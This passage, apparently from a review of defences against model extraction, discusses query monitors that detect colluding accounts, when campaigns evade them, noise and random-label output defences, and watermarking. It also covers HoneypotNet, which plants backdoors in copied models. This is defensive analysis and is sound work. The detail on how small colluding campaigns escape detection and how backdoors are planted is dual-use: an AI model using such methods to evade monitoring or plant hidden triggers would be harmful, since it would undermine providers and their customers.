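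The most careful recent evaluation on text is Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). Khilar developed a monitor on about a million real chat messages, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of traffic. The monitor searches for groups of accounts whose topics depart from past traffic in the same direction. In 86% to 100% of the later weeks, it detected simulated campaigns that sent questions from standard datasets, with about 2% false alarms. In the earlier development weeks, methods that judge accounts one by one caught almost none of these campaigns.

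The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising frequent false alarms. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluding accounts would be 0.05%. Detection still had some value in the tests, because campaigns that escaped every detector transferred at most 42% as much capability as a detectable campaign.

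A provider should also be wary of very low false-alarm rates measured on datasets. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares each window of 1,500 text queries with past honest traffic. It reports detecting every window made up entirely of attack queries, with 0.3% false alarms. A version of PRADA adapted to text detected 77.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on weekly chat traffic, false alarms rose to 11.6%, probably partly because real users' topics change from week to week.

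Some honest behaviour looks exactly like extraction. In Khilar's development weeks, simulated customers who ran a standard maths test from 3 or 10 accounts triggered the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. Better statistics can't solve this. Suppose that in 5% of weeks an honest group sends queries with the same distribution as an attacker's. A detector that catches the attacker with probability p also flags that group with probability p, so its false-alarm rate is at least 0.05p. To keep false alarms at 1%, p can't exceed 20%. The argument doesn't depend on the queries being text, so it also applies to image services.

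### Altering the answers

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training, for example by adding noise to the confidence scores in every answer, which requires no detector. Mei and colleagues point out that the noise has to stay small because honest customers receive it too. If it never changes the top label, it gives almost no protection against an attacker who trains on labels alone. Juuti and colleagues found that substitutes trained on labels alone agreed with the victim about as often as those trained on full probabilities.

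This kind of noise doesn't harm honest customers who need only the label, but it harms those who rely on the confidence. Suppose a customer has a person check every image with a confidence below 80%. Noise that lowers a confidence from 85% to 70% causes a needless check, and noise that raises it from 70% to 85% lets an uncertain image go unchecked.

A defender can instead alter answers only for suspicious accounts, which allows much larger changes. Juuti and colleagues suggested returning the second or third most likely class after an alarm. Mei and colleagues return a random label. Their detector, D-ADD, keeps a window of each account's recent queries and compares the mean and spread of their features, class by class, with those of the training data. They assume that honest users' queries are generally more like the training data than an attacker's. They report strong protection with little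 effect on honest users.

Under this approach, most honest customers get normal answers, but it harms those the detector flags by mistake. With ten classes, a random label is right only 10% of the time, and the customer may not notice for some time. Blocking the account would be less harmful in that respect, because the customer would know to complain. Customers with unusual images are most at risk. In their survey of extraction defences, Zhao and colleagues also warn that overly sensitive detectors can disrupt service for legitimate users.

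### Making copies traceable

A third response is to let extraction go ahead but make the copy identifiable. Owners have long used watermarks for this, training a model to give chosen labels to a secret set of images. If a suspect model gives the same unusual labels, the owner has evidence of copying. But a substitute learns only from the attacker's queries, which are unlikely to include the secret images, so the watermark can disappear during extraction. *DeepTracer* (2025) tries to prevent this by tying the watermark closely to the main task, so that a substitute learns the watermark along with the task.

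*HoneypotNet* (2025) combines tracing with altered answers. It replaces the victim's last layer with one whose answers plant a backdoor in copies trained on them. These copies give a wrong label chosen by the owner whenever an image carries a particular pattern. The owner can use the pattern to test whether a suspect model is a copy, or to make a copy fail.

Neither method requires the owner to identify attackers, so neither can lock out an honest customer by mistake. But every customer uses the modified model and shares any loss of accuracy. With HoneypotNet, a customer who has permission to train on the answers could also end up with a backdoored model. Both methods need a very low rate of false matches, because a match with an independently trained model would lead to a false accusation. The owner can test only a copy it can query, so it may never test a substitute that an attacker keeps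 private.
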